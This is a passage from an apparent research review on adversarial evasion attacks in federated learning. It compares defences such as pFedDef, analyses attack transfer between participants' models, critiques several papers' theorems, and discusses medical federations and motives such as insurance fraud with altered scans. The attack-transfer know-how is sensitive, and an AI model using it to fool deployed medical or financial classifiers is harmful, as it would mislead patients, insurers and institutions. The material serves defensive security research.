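If the attack works because everyone has the same weights, an obvious remedy is to give participants different ones. Kim and colleagues tested this with FedEM, the personalised method mentioned above. FedEM assumes that each participant's data are a mixture of a few underlying kinds, three in these experiments. The participants jointly train one component model $h_m$ for each kind, and participant $c$ combines the components in its own proportions:

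$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m(x), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m} = 1$$

A participant whose data are mostly of the first kind gives the most weight to the first component. The attacker runs PGD on its own combination of components and hopes that the resulting inputs also fool the victim's combination.

pFedDef adds adversarial training to FedEM. Every few rounds, each participant uses its current model to replace part of its training data with adversarial examples. The federation sets a target share, and participants with computing power to spare exceed it to make up for those that fall short. Suppose the target is 15% and two participants have equally many records with the same mixture of kinds. If one cannot generate any adversarial examples, the other generates 30%. The components are common to both, so some of the robustness reaches the participant that did none of the work.

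The first version of the study compares six ways of training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4.0:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, internal attacker | Robust accuracy, external attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Shared model (FedAvg) | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Personalised models (FedEM) | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Alone, with adversarial training | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
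| Shared, with adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Personalised, with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Personalisation alone achieved very little, since a fellow participant still fooled the victim nine times out of ten. Combining it with adversarial training helped much more. pFedDef, which combines the two, raised robust accuracy against a participant from 0.30 to 0.48, the 60% relative improvement that Kim and colleagues report in their abstract.

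With pFedDef, however, robust accuracy against an outsider fell from 0.77 to 0.62, so it is the better choice only for a federation that worries more about attacks from its members than from outsiders. Clean accuracy was 0.66, which means the models misclassified 34% of unaltered images, compared with 7% for the undefended shared model. A hospital or bank would face those extra errors in daily use, even if no one attacked.

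Results were weaker on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 labels. With 50 participants, robust accuracy against an internal attacker was 0.01 for the shared model, 0.03 for FedEM, 0.07 for the shared model with adversarial training and 0.16 for pFedDef. pFedDef more than doubled the next-best figure, but the attack still succeeded most of the time. Clean accuracy was only 0.35, so many of the errors would have happened without the attack.

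Models trained alone have a surprisingly high robust accuracy in the table, 0.38 against another participant, but most of this has little to do with security. They classified only 52% of unaltered images correctly, and a model that has learned little from its inputs also reacts little to changes in them. A model that always gave the same answer could not be evaded, but it would be useless. Adversarial training lowered the robust accuracy of the models trained alone from 0.38 to 0.30, probably because they had too little data to learn a harder task.

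The choice of test images further complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues' measure includes errors that the victim's model would have made without any attack. Local and personalised models probably made many of these errors, because the altered images came from the attacker's data, and a model fitted to the victim's data may have rarely seen images with those labels. The robust accuracies of such models may therefore understate how much the differences between the models protected them.

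The experiments also favour personalisation through their choice of data. Kim and colleagues built the data from three underlying groups, the structure FedEM assumes, and concentrated on participants whose data were especially different. Real institutions' data may not fall into such clear groups, and two retail banks in one country may have very similar customers.

### Measuring how alike two models are

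Kim and colleagues used two measures to explain why some attacks transferred and others did not. Their public code, *pFedDef v1*, computes both.

The first is *inter-boundary distance*. A decision boundary separates the inputs that a model labels one way from those it labels another. Starting from an input $x$ that both models classify correctly, one moves in a fixed direction $d$ and records how far each model lets one go before its answer changes:

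$$N_d(h,x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : h(x+\epsilon d) \neq h(x)\}$$

$$I_d(h_A,h_V,x) = |N_d(h_A,x) - N_d(h_V,x)|$$

The direction may point to the nearest real example with a different label, which shows how similarly the two models divide ordinary data, or to an adversarial example made on the attacker's model, which is more relevant to evasion.

Suppose that the first two banks keep their own local filters, with weights (1, -1) and (2, -1), instead of using the average. Both flag the payment (0.6, 0.5), with scores of 0.1 and 0.7. To get past its own filter with the smallest change, the first bank lowers the first feature and raises the second by equal amounts. The payment passes the first bank's filter after a distance of 0.07 and the second bank's after 0.33, so the inter-boundary distance is 0.26. A change just large enough to fool the first filter is therefore much too small to fool the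 second.

If the second bank attacks the first, the direction that works best on its own filter has a distance to the boundary of 0.31 for its own filter and 0.07 for the first bank's. The inter-boundary distance is 0.24, almost the same as before, but this time the attack works, because any alteration in that direction large enough to get past the second bank's filter is more than large enough to get past the first bank's. The inter-boundary distance is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the victim's model is harder or easier to fool than the attacker's.

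*Gradient alignment* compares the directions in which the two models are weakest. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of their losses with respect to the input:

$$\frac{\nabla_x L_A \cdot \nabla_x L_V}{\|\nabla_x L_A\|\,\|\nabla_x L_V\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the same small change does the most damage to both models, and 0 means that the attacker's best change has no first-order effect on the victim. The value for the two banks is 0.95, so the first bank knows almost exactly how to alter the payment and will fail only if it can't make a large enough change.

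When all participants share one model, the inter-boundary distance is 0 and the alignment is 1. On CIFAR-10, in the first version of the study, the average inter-boundary distance in the adversarial direction was 10.0 for FedEM and 49.7 for models trained alone. Robust accuracy rose with this distance, from 0.00 for the shared model to 0.10 for FedEM and 0.38 for models trained alone. Adversarial training increased the distance further for both FedEM and local training.

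The relationship was much weaker on MovieLens, a set of film ratings that the model used to sort users into five groups. The distance was 0.10 for FedEM and 10.21 for models trained alone, but robust accuracy barely differed, at 0.10 and 0.12. The measure can help explain a result after the fact, but treating a large distance as evidence that a federation is safe would be risky.

### A bound based on the participants' data

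Measuring either quantity requires both models. Xiong and colleagues instead tried to predict transfer from how much the attacker's data differ from the victim's. Their theorem builds on the earlier inequality, under which the two models' losses on an adversarial example differ by at most $\iota$ times the distance between their weights. They then had to bound that distance.

In FedProx, attacker and victim both start the round from the same global weights. Each then takes $m$ gradient steps on its own data, with learning rate $\eta$. Two things can push the models apart at each step. The participants have different proportions of each label, so they average the gradients differently. And once their weights differ at all, they compute different gradients even for the same data. The proof combines these into a limit on the distance after one more step:

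$$\|w_A^{j+1} - w_V^{j+1}\| \le b\,\|w_A^{j} - w_V^{j}\| + \eta\,G_j\,D, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the participants' label proportions, and $G_j$ is the largest gradient for any label on the attacker's model after $j$ steps. The constant $\gamma$ limits how quickly gradients change as the weights change, and $\mu$ is the strength of the FedProx penalty. The distance is zero at the start of the round, so applying the limit $m$ times gives

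$$|L(w_A,x',y) - L(w_V,x',y)| \le \iota\,\eta\,D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_{m-1-l}$$

The printed theorem differs from this in two places. It has a plus sign between $D$ and the sum, where the proof has a product. More seriously, it defines $D$ by adding up the differences between label proportions *before* taking the norm:

$$\Big\|\sum_{c} p_V(c) - p_A(c)\Big\|$$

Each participant's proportions add up to one, so this expression is always zero. Suppose 2% of one bank's payments are fraudulent and 5% of another's. The differences are -0.03 for fraud and +0.03 for legitimate payments, which cancel. With $D = 0$, the product form would imply that any two participants' models have the same loss on every input, which is false. With the printed plus sign, the difference in data would drop out of the bound.

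Taking the absolute value for each label fixes this:

$$D = \sum_c |p_V(c) - p_A(c)|$$

The banks' $D$ is then 0.06, and the largest possible value is 2, for participants with no labels in common. The proof works with this definition, which Xiong and colleagues also used in their experiments, so the mistake is only in the formula.

The corrected theorem supports the claim that attacks transfer between models trained on similar data, because a small $D$ keeps the models close together. It does not show that training on different data protects against transfer. A large $D$ only raises the upper limit on the distance between the models, so they may still be close. Models with different weights can also behave the same way. For example, the filters (1, -1) and (1.6, -1.6) are 0.85 apart in their weights but classify every payment identically.

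The bound also doesn't account for differences among inputs with the same label. The proof assumes that these inputs have the same distribution everywhere, so that only the proportions of labels vary. Two hospitals with equal shares of pneumonia cases have $D = 0$ even if they use different scanners and treat different age groups. Two banks with the same rate of fraud also have $D = 0$, even if they face different kinds of fraud. Models in these cases could differ much more than the theorem allows.

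The distance between participants' models resets to zero in every round, because all participants return to the global weights. The models therefore cannot drift further apart over years of training than they can in a single round. A stronger FedProx penalty lowers $b$ and tightens this limit, so a setting that federations use to stabilize training also helps attacks transfer. If the participants deploy the global model itself, the distance is zero whatever their data.

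### What the experiments add to the theorem

Xiong and colleagues tested the relationship on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with 10 and 100 participants. Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the models' weights grew. The loss gap grew with $D$, with moderate rank correlations of just over 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Differences in label proportions had an effect, but most of the variation came from other factors.

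The effect was also too small to protect anyone. The attackers used four iterative variants of FGSM on their own local models, with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy of undefended victims fell below 1% under every attack, on both datasets and with both network designs, whether or not the participants had similar data. Xiong and colleagues write that the attacks tended to be slightly less effective when the data differed, but the difference isn't visible in their table because both columns list only "below 1%".

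Their defence combines adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which breaks an image into simple patterns ordered by strength, and learns during training which patterns to weaken. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised robust accuracy by between 1 and 9 percentage points. The largest gains came on CIFAR-10 with dissimilar data, where one network's accuracy against a typical attack rose from 47% to 56%. On SVHN with dissimilar data, the same network's robust accuracy was only 29%, although it classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. The filter is part of the model, so a participant could account for it when computing gradients, which might make the attack more effective.

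Adversarial training was much less effective when participants' data differed. After adversarial training alone, that CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 81% with similar data and 47% with dissimilar data. On SVHN, the figures were 60% and 26%. Participants with dissimilar data also trained for three passes between averages instead of one, so the data may not account for the whole drop. Dissimilar data would plausibly matter, though, because each participant hardens the model against alterations of its own inputs, which may be unlike the inputs that other participants need to protect.

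Kim and colleagues found the opposite. Their adversarially trained shared model became less robust to internal attacks as the participants' data became more alike. Their attacker had the victim's exact weights, while Xiong and colleagues' attacker had to rely on transfer, and the two studies used different attack budgets. Together, the studies do not show whether diverse data help or harm a hardened federation.

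### When differences between models protect

Fan and Chen (2026), in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, found that common personalised methods were more vulnerable to attacks from a fellow participant than centrally trained models were to transferred attacks. This result and that of Kim and colleagues can both hold, because they rest on different comparisons. A personalised model can be safer than a shared model whose exact weights the attacker holds, but more exposed than a model when the attacker has never seen any related models. Li and colleagues found that dissimilar data and averaging reduce transfer when the attacker has to train its own surrogate. Whether personalisation protects an institution depends on what it would otherwise have used.

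The gain also depends on how much of the model is really private. Under FedEM, the server returns all three components to every participant, so the attacker lacks only the proportions in which the victim combines them. Because the three proportions add up to one, the attacker has to guess only two numbers. It could try a range of plausible proportions and look for an alteration that works on all of them.

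In a similar test, Kim and colleagues gave each of up to three colluding attackers one component and averaged the attackers' alterations. The attack succeeded more often against undefended FedEM as more attackers joined, while pFedDef resisted it much better. They presented this as an attack by several participants, but a single FedEM participant already has all three components and could mount it alone.

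Many other personalised methods share the early layers of a network, which extract features from the input, and keep only the last layers private. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) shows that private layers can give little protection against a backdoor. It simulates a federation of four participants predicting how long jet engines will last. Private output layers cut the prediction error from about 18 flight cycles to 15, which is a good reason to personalise apart from security. But when one participant planted a backdoor, the trigger worked on the honest participants' models 63% of the time and on the attacker's own model 62% of the time. The backdoor acted on the shared layers, so the honest participants' models were as vulnerable as the attacker's despite their private layers.

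A backdoor is a form of poisoning, so it is only an analogy for evasion. But an evasion attacker could also target the shared layers, by looking for an alteration to the input that changes the features they extract. The victim's private layers would then receive misleading features, however much those layers differed from the attacker's.

If a participant trains the model further on its private data after the federation has finished, all the weights change and the attacker never sees the result. Kim and colleagues tried this with a shared model that had already undergone adversarial training. Robustness to attacks from other participants rose steadily with each round of local training. Clean accuracy rose at first, then fell as the models began to fit their small local datasets too closely. A hospital that adapts a hardened model to its own patients may therefore gain some protection without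 losing clean accuracy, but it would have to test how much further training the model can take. The same adaptation made little difference to pFedDef, whose models already differed between participants.

Later work combines personalisation and adversarial training in large pretrained models. In *Lorica* (2025), participants fine-tune a small set of additional weights instead of the whole network. They all still share the pretrained part, and if it is a public model, outsiders have it too.

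## Whether federated models are more exposed than centrally trained ones

A federated model could be more exposed than a centrally trained one in three ways. It might fail more often under the same white-box attack, adversarial examples made on other models might transfer to it more easily, or more people might hold its weights. On current evidence, federated training makes little practical difference to white-box attacks on undefended models, because these attacks usually succeed either way. Its effect on transfer depends on how the attacker trains the surrogate model. Its clearest disadvantage is that it gives more people access to the weights.

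### The same white-box attack on both models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) makes the most direct comparison. It is the first version of the study that gave the Gboard example, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2024.

One experiment compared a federated model trained on CIFAR-10, divided into 100 equal parts with similar data, with a central model trained on the whole dataset. It tested both ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, and a much smaller network common in federated learning research. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

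The central models ended up more accurate on unaltered images, which makes the robustness figures harder to compare. Li and colleagues therefore also compared versions that they had stopped at about the same clean accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Network | Central, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Central, full training | Federated, full training |
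|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.01 (90.20) | 0.05 (90.29) | 0.40 (95.24) | 0.02 (92.31) |
| Small network | 1.24 (75.06) | 3.68 (75.09) | 0.35 (82.41) | 3.98 (76.83) |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 23.27 (81.23) | 36.44 (80.05) | 46.09 (89.46) | 39.11 (81.05) |

Li and colleagues concluded that federated models are more robust when clean accuracy is comparable. This means very little for the undefended ResNet50, because the central model classified only one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly after they were altered, and the federated model only five. After full training the order reversed, and the central model got 40 right while the federated model got two.

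The gap was wider on ImageNet200, a set of photographs with 200 labels. At a clean accuracy of about 55%, the central model had a robust accuracy of 3.68% and the federated model 13.42%. The attack still made the federated model misclassify about three quarters of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. Ten steps of PGD is also a fairly mild test. With attacks of 100 steps, Xiong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of undefended federated models to below 1% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, even without the victim's exact weights.

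### Whether stopping early is fair

For the adversarially trained ResNet50, which model is more robust depends on when training stops. The federated model leads by 13 percentage points when both stop at about 80% clean accuracy, but the centrally trained model leads by 7 points when both finish training.

Li and colleagues attribute the central model's lead after full training to its higher clean accuracy. This is partly right, since a model that misclassifies an image will rarely classify an altered version of it correctly. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy adjusts for this without stopping training early. After full training, the adjustment removes most of the gap but leaves the central model slightly ahead, at 52% to the federated model's 48%.

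Early stopping also held back the central model more than the federated one. Between the early stop and the end of training, the central model gained 8 points of clean accuracy and 23 points of robust accuracy, while the federated model gained 1 and 3. The matched comparison therefore compares a central model midway through training with a federated model that had almost finished.

Matching the models on accuracy makes sense if the question is whether federated training itself makes a network more robust at a given accuracy. The experiment can't fully answer that either, because the training settings differed. The central model used a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, while the federated model used a rate of 0.1 without momentum. Either difference could affect robustness. A better test would keep the settings as similar as possible and plot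 robust accuracy against clean accuracy throughout both runs, rather than compare the models at one point.

For a hospital deciding whether to join a federation, the practical question is which of the two finished models would be harder to fool. The relevant figures are those after full training, because nobody would deploy a central model at 81% clean accuracy if further training would bring it to 89% and double its robustness. In those figures, the central model is modestly more robust if the developers use adversarial training. Without adversarial training, neither model offers useful protection.

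### Transfer between central and federated models

For an attacker without the weights, what matters is how well adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate. Li and colleagues trained surrogates both ways and tested each against both kinds of target. These are the transfer rates, in per cent:

| Surrogate | Central target | Federated target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, central | 91.48 | 71.94 |
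| ResNet50, federated | 97.67 | 99.83 |
| Small network, central | 68.19 | 56.59 |
| Small network, federated | 71.84 | 76.32 |

A federated model is safer than a centrally trained one when the attacker trains the surrogate model centrally. On ResNet50, the attack transfers to the federated model 72% of the time, compared with 91% for the centrally trained model.

But the attacker chooses the surrogate, and the federated surrogate worked better against both targets. With it, the federated target was slightly more exposed than the central one (99.8% against 97.7% for ResNet50, and 76% against 72% for the small network). The protection seen with a central surrogate therefore disappears once the attacker learns or guesses that the target is federated.

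An attacker can train a surrogate this way without partners, by splitting a dataset into parts on one computer and running FedAvg among them. The split doesn't have to match the target's. Li and colleagues compared surrogates that used the target's own division of the data with surrogates that used a different random division, and found no significant difference in transfer over four repetitions (p = 0.39).

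Central and federated training may produce different decision boundaries, which would explain why examples transfer best between models trained in the same way. It wouldn't explain why the federated surrogate was also better against central targets. Averaging may remove some of the quirks of individual training runs, so that the surrogate's gradients point towards weaknesses that most models share, but nobody seems to have tested this.

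Training stopped early for all the models in these tests, at 90% clean accuracy for ResNet50 and 75% for the small network. The centrally trained models were further from their final accuracy than the federated ones, so the rates could be different for fully trained models.

### Surrogates built from participants' data

Those surrogates used the full training set, which no participant in a federation has. Li and colleagues' main attack is more realistic. Participants barred from reading the weights train honestly, then pool their own records to build the surrogate.

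With 100 participants, attacks made using a plain ResNet50 surrogate had a transfer rate of about 2.5% when the surrogate was trained on one attacker's data. The rate rose to 58% with data from ten attackers and 90% with data from twenty, then fell to 84% with thirty and about 70% with the whole dataset.

To explain why more data made the attack less effective, Li and colleagues propose that two things limit transfer. A surrogate trained on very little data is inaccurate, so its decision boundaries are far from the target's. More data fixes that but leaves the mismatch between a centrally trained surrogate and a federated target. They tested this by training the surrogate in a federated manner on the same pooled data. The decline disappeared, and the transfer rate rose to 99%.

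Attackers can also make up for a lack of data. Li and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and added randomly modified copies of the training images. The transfer rate rose to 36% for one attacker, 48% for two, 70% for five and 80% for seven. With AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone, ten attackers reached 85%.

Small federations were more exposed. With ten participants, one attacker exceeded 60% and two reached 90%. With thirty participants, three attackers exceeded 70% and five reached 90%.

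These results are consistent with each other if an attack's success depends on the attackers' share of the data. Two participants out of ten, five out of thirty and twenty out of a hundred all hold between 17% and 20% of the data, and all reached about 90%. A hospital in a federation of ten equal members holds as much of the data as ten of the hundred participants in the main experiment, so it can do alone what those ten would have to do together.

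A surrogate trained on other data from the same distribution transferred less well than one trained on the federation's own records. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, which has different labels, was ineffective. Li and colleagues also compared their attack with one that trains the surrogate on the target's outputs for queries. The query attack did slightly better than their basic version, but it needed 500 queries to obtain as many labelled images as one participant already had. The federated surrogate beat the query attack at every number of attackers.

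Members of an ordinary federation of hospitals or banks wouldn't need this attack, because they have the model's weights. The attack matters if the federation seals the model inside protected software, because a single large member would still have a good chance of evading it.

However, this is not a reason to prefer central training, because a hospital that sends copies of its records to a central trainer normally keeps the originals and could build the same surrogate from them. Li and colleagues found that attacks also transferred better to centrally trained models as the attackers' share of the data grew.

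### Averaging and dispersed data

According to Li and colleagues, the federated models resist attacks developed on a centrally trained surrogate because the data are dispersed among participants and the server averages the results. They varied each of these features and measured how well attacks transferred from such a surrogate.

Dividing the same dataset among more participants reduced transfer, with a rank correlation of -0.63 for ResNet50 and -0.83 for the small network. Transfer also fell when each participant had fewer of the ten labels. Varying the mixture of labels or the number of records among participants reduced transfer to ResNet50 but had no detectable effect on transfer to the small network.

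Averaging more participants per round had one of the most consistent effects, with correlations between -0.71 and -0.83. To explain it, Li and colleagues use a standard result about the average of $n$ independently trained models. Its expected squared error on adversarial inputs is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

The bias is the error that remains in the average of all such models, and the variance measures how much individual models differ from that average. If the squared bias is 0.30 and the variance is 0.10, one model has an expected error of 0.40, an average of ten has 0.31, and an average of a hundred has 0.301.

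This result only partly applies to federated learning. It concerns the average of the models' *outputs*, while FedAvg averages their *weights*. It also assumes independent models, whereas FedAvg participants start every round from the same weights. Averaging also does not reduce the models' shared bias, so an adversarial example that exploits a weakness common to all of them, the kind most likely to transfer, will still work on their average.

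One of Li and colleagues' own checks also raises doubts about averaging as the explanation. When they replaced the ordinary average with other rules, including Krum, transfer still fell as more participants took part in each round. Standard Krum keeps only one participant's update, so unless they used a variant that averages several, something other than averaging must have contributed to the decline.

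Whatever the mechanism, it should protect small federations less than large ones. A federation with one participant is central training, so the difference between the two has to disappear as the number of participants falls toward one. Each member of a small federation also has a larger share of the data, which makes its local model more like a central one. And the server can't average more updates than there are members. By the formula, averaging three banks' models would leave a third of the variance, while averaging a hundred would leave a hundredth.

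The formula also suggests that ten members would get most of the benefit of averaging, since only a tenth of the variance would remain. But when Li and colleagues limited the number of labels per participant, transfer was consistently higher with 10 participants than with 100. A typical cross-silo federation is therefore in the range where the claimed protection is weakest.

### The theoretical argument

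Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why central surrogates transfer less well to federated models. It concerns the cosine $R$ between the two models' input gradients, the same gradient alignment that Kim and colleagues measured. A higher $R$ means better transfer. For a simple model with a convex loss, the theorem gives a lower bound of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \frac{a\,(T+b)}{H+c}, \qquad H = H_0 + 8(E-1)^2G^2 + \frac{4E^2G^2}{K}$$

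Here $T$ is the total number of gradient steps, $E$ is the number of local steps between averages, $K$ is the number of participants included in each round's average, and $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. $H_0$ covers the noise in the gradients and the differences between participants' data, while $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for terms that stay constant unless $E$ is very large.

Central training corresponds to $E = 1$ and $K = 1$, which gives $H = H_0 + 4G^2$. A federation that averages ten participants after five local steps has $H = H_0 + 138G^2$. The larger $H$ increases the denominator and so reduces the lower bound, and Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer less well to the federated model.

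That does not follow, because the true value can be well above its lower bound. If $R$ is at least 0.2 for the federated model and at least 0.5 for the central one, the actual values could still be 0.9 for the federated model and 0.6 for the central one. To prove that $R$ is lower for the federated model, the theorem would also need an upper bound for that model that lies below the central model's lower bound.

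The federated model doesn't always have the lower bound either. If the ten participants average after every step, $H$ is only $H_0 + 0.4G^2$, and the federated model's bound is higher. Averaging more participants hindered the attacker in the experiments, even though increasing $K$ raises the bound, which would suggest the opposite.

A more basic problem is that the bound grows in proportion to the length of training $T$, so after enough steps the theorem would require a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible. The error comes from the proof's assumption that the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss is at least $\|\theta'\|\,\|\theta_*\|$, where $\theta'$ are the trained weights and $\theta_*$ the best ones. When training succeeds and $\theta'$ reaches $\theta_*$, the gap is zero but the product is generally positive.

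The evidence for lower transfer therefore comes only from the experiments. Their results are fairly consistent for central surrogates, and Li and colleagues saw similar trends on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet200. But federated surrogates worked well, so the experiments don't support a general claim that federated models resist transferred attacks.

### Other comparisons

Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, finding that attacks affect federated models more than central ones. Their data came from 19 households in London, Ontario. Each input was 24 hourly readings of one day's electricity use, and the model classified the day as normal or abnormal. The researchers created the abnormal days by adding drops and spikes to real ones.

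They trained two kinds of network on clean data and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The attack success rate is the percentage of predictions that changed:

| Network and attack | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, FGSM | 49.4 | 53.0 |
| LSTM, PGD | 86.8 | 78.6 |
| Transformer, FGSM | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| Transformer, PGD | 82.0 | 76.2 |

Telila and colleagues write that both attacks succeeded more often against the federated models. Their figures support this for FGSM but show the reverse for PGD, the stronger attack.

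Even the FGSM result is weaker than it looks, because the success rate counts every changed prediction, including wrong ones that the attack happened to correct. With only two labels, comparing the success rate with the fall in accuracy separates the two kinds of change. For the LSTM, FGSM turned a correct prediction into a wrong one on about 47% of all days, in both the central and the federated model. The federated model had made more mistakes before the attack, so the attack corrected more of them. By the same calculation, the gap for the transformer falls from 10 percentage points to about 2.5.

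The federated models were less accurate than the centrally trained ones before the attack, by 4 points for the LSTM and nearly 10 for the transformer, and Telila and colleagues did not match the models on accuracy. Their evasion results don't show that either kind of training is safer. The test is still useful because it used data other than photographs, and here too both kinds of model failed badly under PGD.

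How the server combines the updates may matter more than whether training is federated. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, trained medical image classifiers with five participants and four federated methods. Under their weakest PGD attack on organ images, accuracy was 77% for FedAvg, 6% for FedProx, and 3% and 1% for two methods that keep part of the model local.

These classifiers used a large pretrained network that stayed fixed during training. When Fime and colleagues trained the whole network instead, FedAvg was only 5% accurate under the same attack, while the other three methods were between 89% and 96% accurate. FedAvg's low accuracy probably reflects failed training, since the attack changed few of its predictions. Fime and colleagues did not run the attacks on a centrally trained model, so their figures can't show whether federation made the models more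 exposed. The figures do show that it would be misleading to treat one federated method, in one setup, as representative of all of them.

For adversarially trained models, most other comparisons favour central training. Xiong and colleagues' central models were more robust than those produced by standard federated adversarial training in every test with similar data. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) found that federated training had a small disadvantage with five participants and a larger one with ten. However, *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a 5% advantage for federated training with ten participants.

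### How many people hold the weights

How many people can access the weights depends on the system around the model, and no robustness test measures it. In the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues state that it is generally wrong to assume attackers have only black-box access in federated learning. They expect attackers to have full white-box access in cross-silo federations. An attacker who joined only an intermediate round has an old version of the weights, which they call stale white-box access.

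Old versions of a federated model can be almost as useful to an attacker as the current one. Li and colleagues saved copies of a federated ResNet50 after 20, 40 and 60 epochs of a run that lasted about 75. Adversarial examples made on these copies fooled the final model 90%, 91% and 95% of the time, compared with 58% for examples made on a basic surrogate built from ten participants' data. The exact values deserve some caution because the same comparison lists 91% for an attack with the final weights, which should be 100% by the study's own definition of transfer. The copies also came from a single training run, so the results don't show how long a former member's copy would remain useful once the federation retrains on new data.

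A federated model has more chances to leak because each member holds a copy of the weights. Suppose each organisation with the weights has a 2% chance per year of losing them to an intruder or a dishonest employee, independently of the others. If one central trainer has the only copy, the annual risk is 2%. In a federation of ten, the chance that at least one copy leaks is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. How much an attacker gains from a leaked copy depends on the defences. Kim and colleagues found the largest gain where adversarial training had already stopped most attacks from outside.

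Central training doesn't always keep the weights in one place. Kairouz and colleagues point out that how an organisation deploys a model is usually separate from how it trained it. If ten hospitals pool their records and the trainer sends each of them the finished model to run locally, there are at least as many copies as in the federation, and the risk of a leak is no lower. But a central trainer can choose to keep the weights and only answer queries, whereas a federation that uses ordinary FedAvg has to share the weights with its members so that they can train.

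## What is at stake in medicine

Four American cancer centres already train shared models on a federated platform. Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins formed the Cancer AI Alliance, whose first eight projects use structured, de-identified records. When the platform launched in October 2025, Dana-Farber said the combined data covered more than 1 million patients.

One federated model now being built might eventually decide which patients with metastatic cancer get early radiation. Up to half of these patients develop tumours in their bones, which can cause fractures and compress the spinal cord. Early radiation may prevent some of this damage, but there are too many patients to treat them all, so the model is meant to find those at highest risk. According to Fred Hutch (2026), each centre trains the model on about 70% of its records and sends the weights to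 the platform, which merges them and returns the updated model to every centre. Researchers there test it on the remaining 30%.

Every centre therefore receives the weights, as in ordinary FedAvg, although how easily an employee could copy them depends on the platform's permissions. For now, only researchers use the model's answers, and they check them against the records of past patients. Someone who altered a record would spoil a research result but not change anyone's treatment. If doctors start using the model to triage new patients, which is the project's long-term aim, a patient wrongly rated "low risk" could miss early radiation, though an attacker at another centre would still need a way to alter the record.

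The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is building a second network. NCI's *Federated Learning* page lists four centres that the institute funds in 2026 to adapt MedGemma, Google's openly released medical model, for matching cancer patients with clinical trials. The centres share only small sets of additional weights, and outsiders can download the rest of the model. The network's next planned model would estimate breast cancer risk from mammograms and genetic variants. NCI is also writing "model cards" that record each model's security protocols and performance, and these would be a natural place to report the results of an adversarial test.

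European projects are at a similar stage. ICT&health reported in September 2026 that seven hospitals were testing the DataTools4Heart platform with real clinical data (*European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*).

### Who would want to fool a medical model

Most discussion of motives is about money. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, looked at US health insurance, where doctors and hospitals want high payments and insurers want low ones. Insurers increasingly use machine learning to screen claims, and providers already shape their claims to get them approved. One common practice is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received.

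Other adjustments are harder to call fraud. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to enter the billing code for metabolic syndrome when a patient was obese, because insurers would probably reject that combination. It recommended entering the codes for the component illnesses, such as hypertension, instead. Every code on the claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen them to avoid a rejection by the insurer's system.

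Finlayson and colleagues knew of no one who had used a computed adversarial example in health care. Fraud with altered scans also requires an insurer that lets a model read scans. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, found no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals, but expected some to start once such models were well established.

Attackers could have other motives. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment to make a trial appear successful. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid could word the notes to get past an algorithm that refuses risky prescriptions. An insurer could make mildly diseased retinas look healthy to avoid paying for surgery. Finlayson thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, noting that people have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade but few have wanted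 to.

In each of these cases, the person who supplies the input wants a different answer from the people who rely on the model. Hospitals in a federation normally all want the correct answer, so they have little reason to attack each other. The conflict arises when an outside body, such as an insurer, uses the federation's model to check claims from member hospitals. A member hospital then has the model's weights and a routine way to submit inputs to the insurer's copy.

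The weights would also help with manipulation that involves no forged data. A dermatologist could take ten photographs of a mole, run them through the practice's own copy of the model and submit the one it rates most dangerous. Finlayson expected that many doctors would be comfortable choosing or rotating images, even if they would never submit another patient's. Adding computed noise to an image would be plain fraud. An otherwise honest practice may therefore be most tempted to use the weights to choose among real images, which requires no gradients.

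### An altered X-ray on its way to a payment

Suppose ten hospitals train a chest X-ray model together, and an insurer uses it to confirm suspicious findings before it pays for a CT scan and a biopsy. An employee at one of the hospitals wants the insurer to pay for these procedures for a patient whose X-ray is normal. The attack has to get through several steps:

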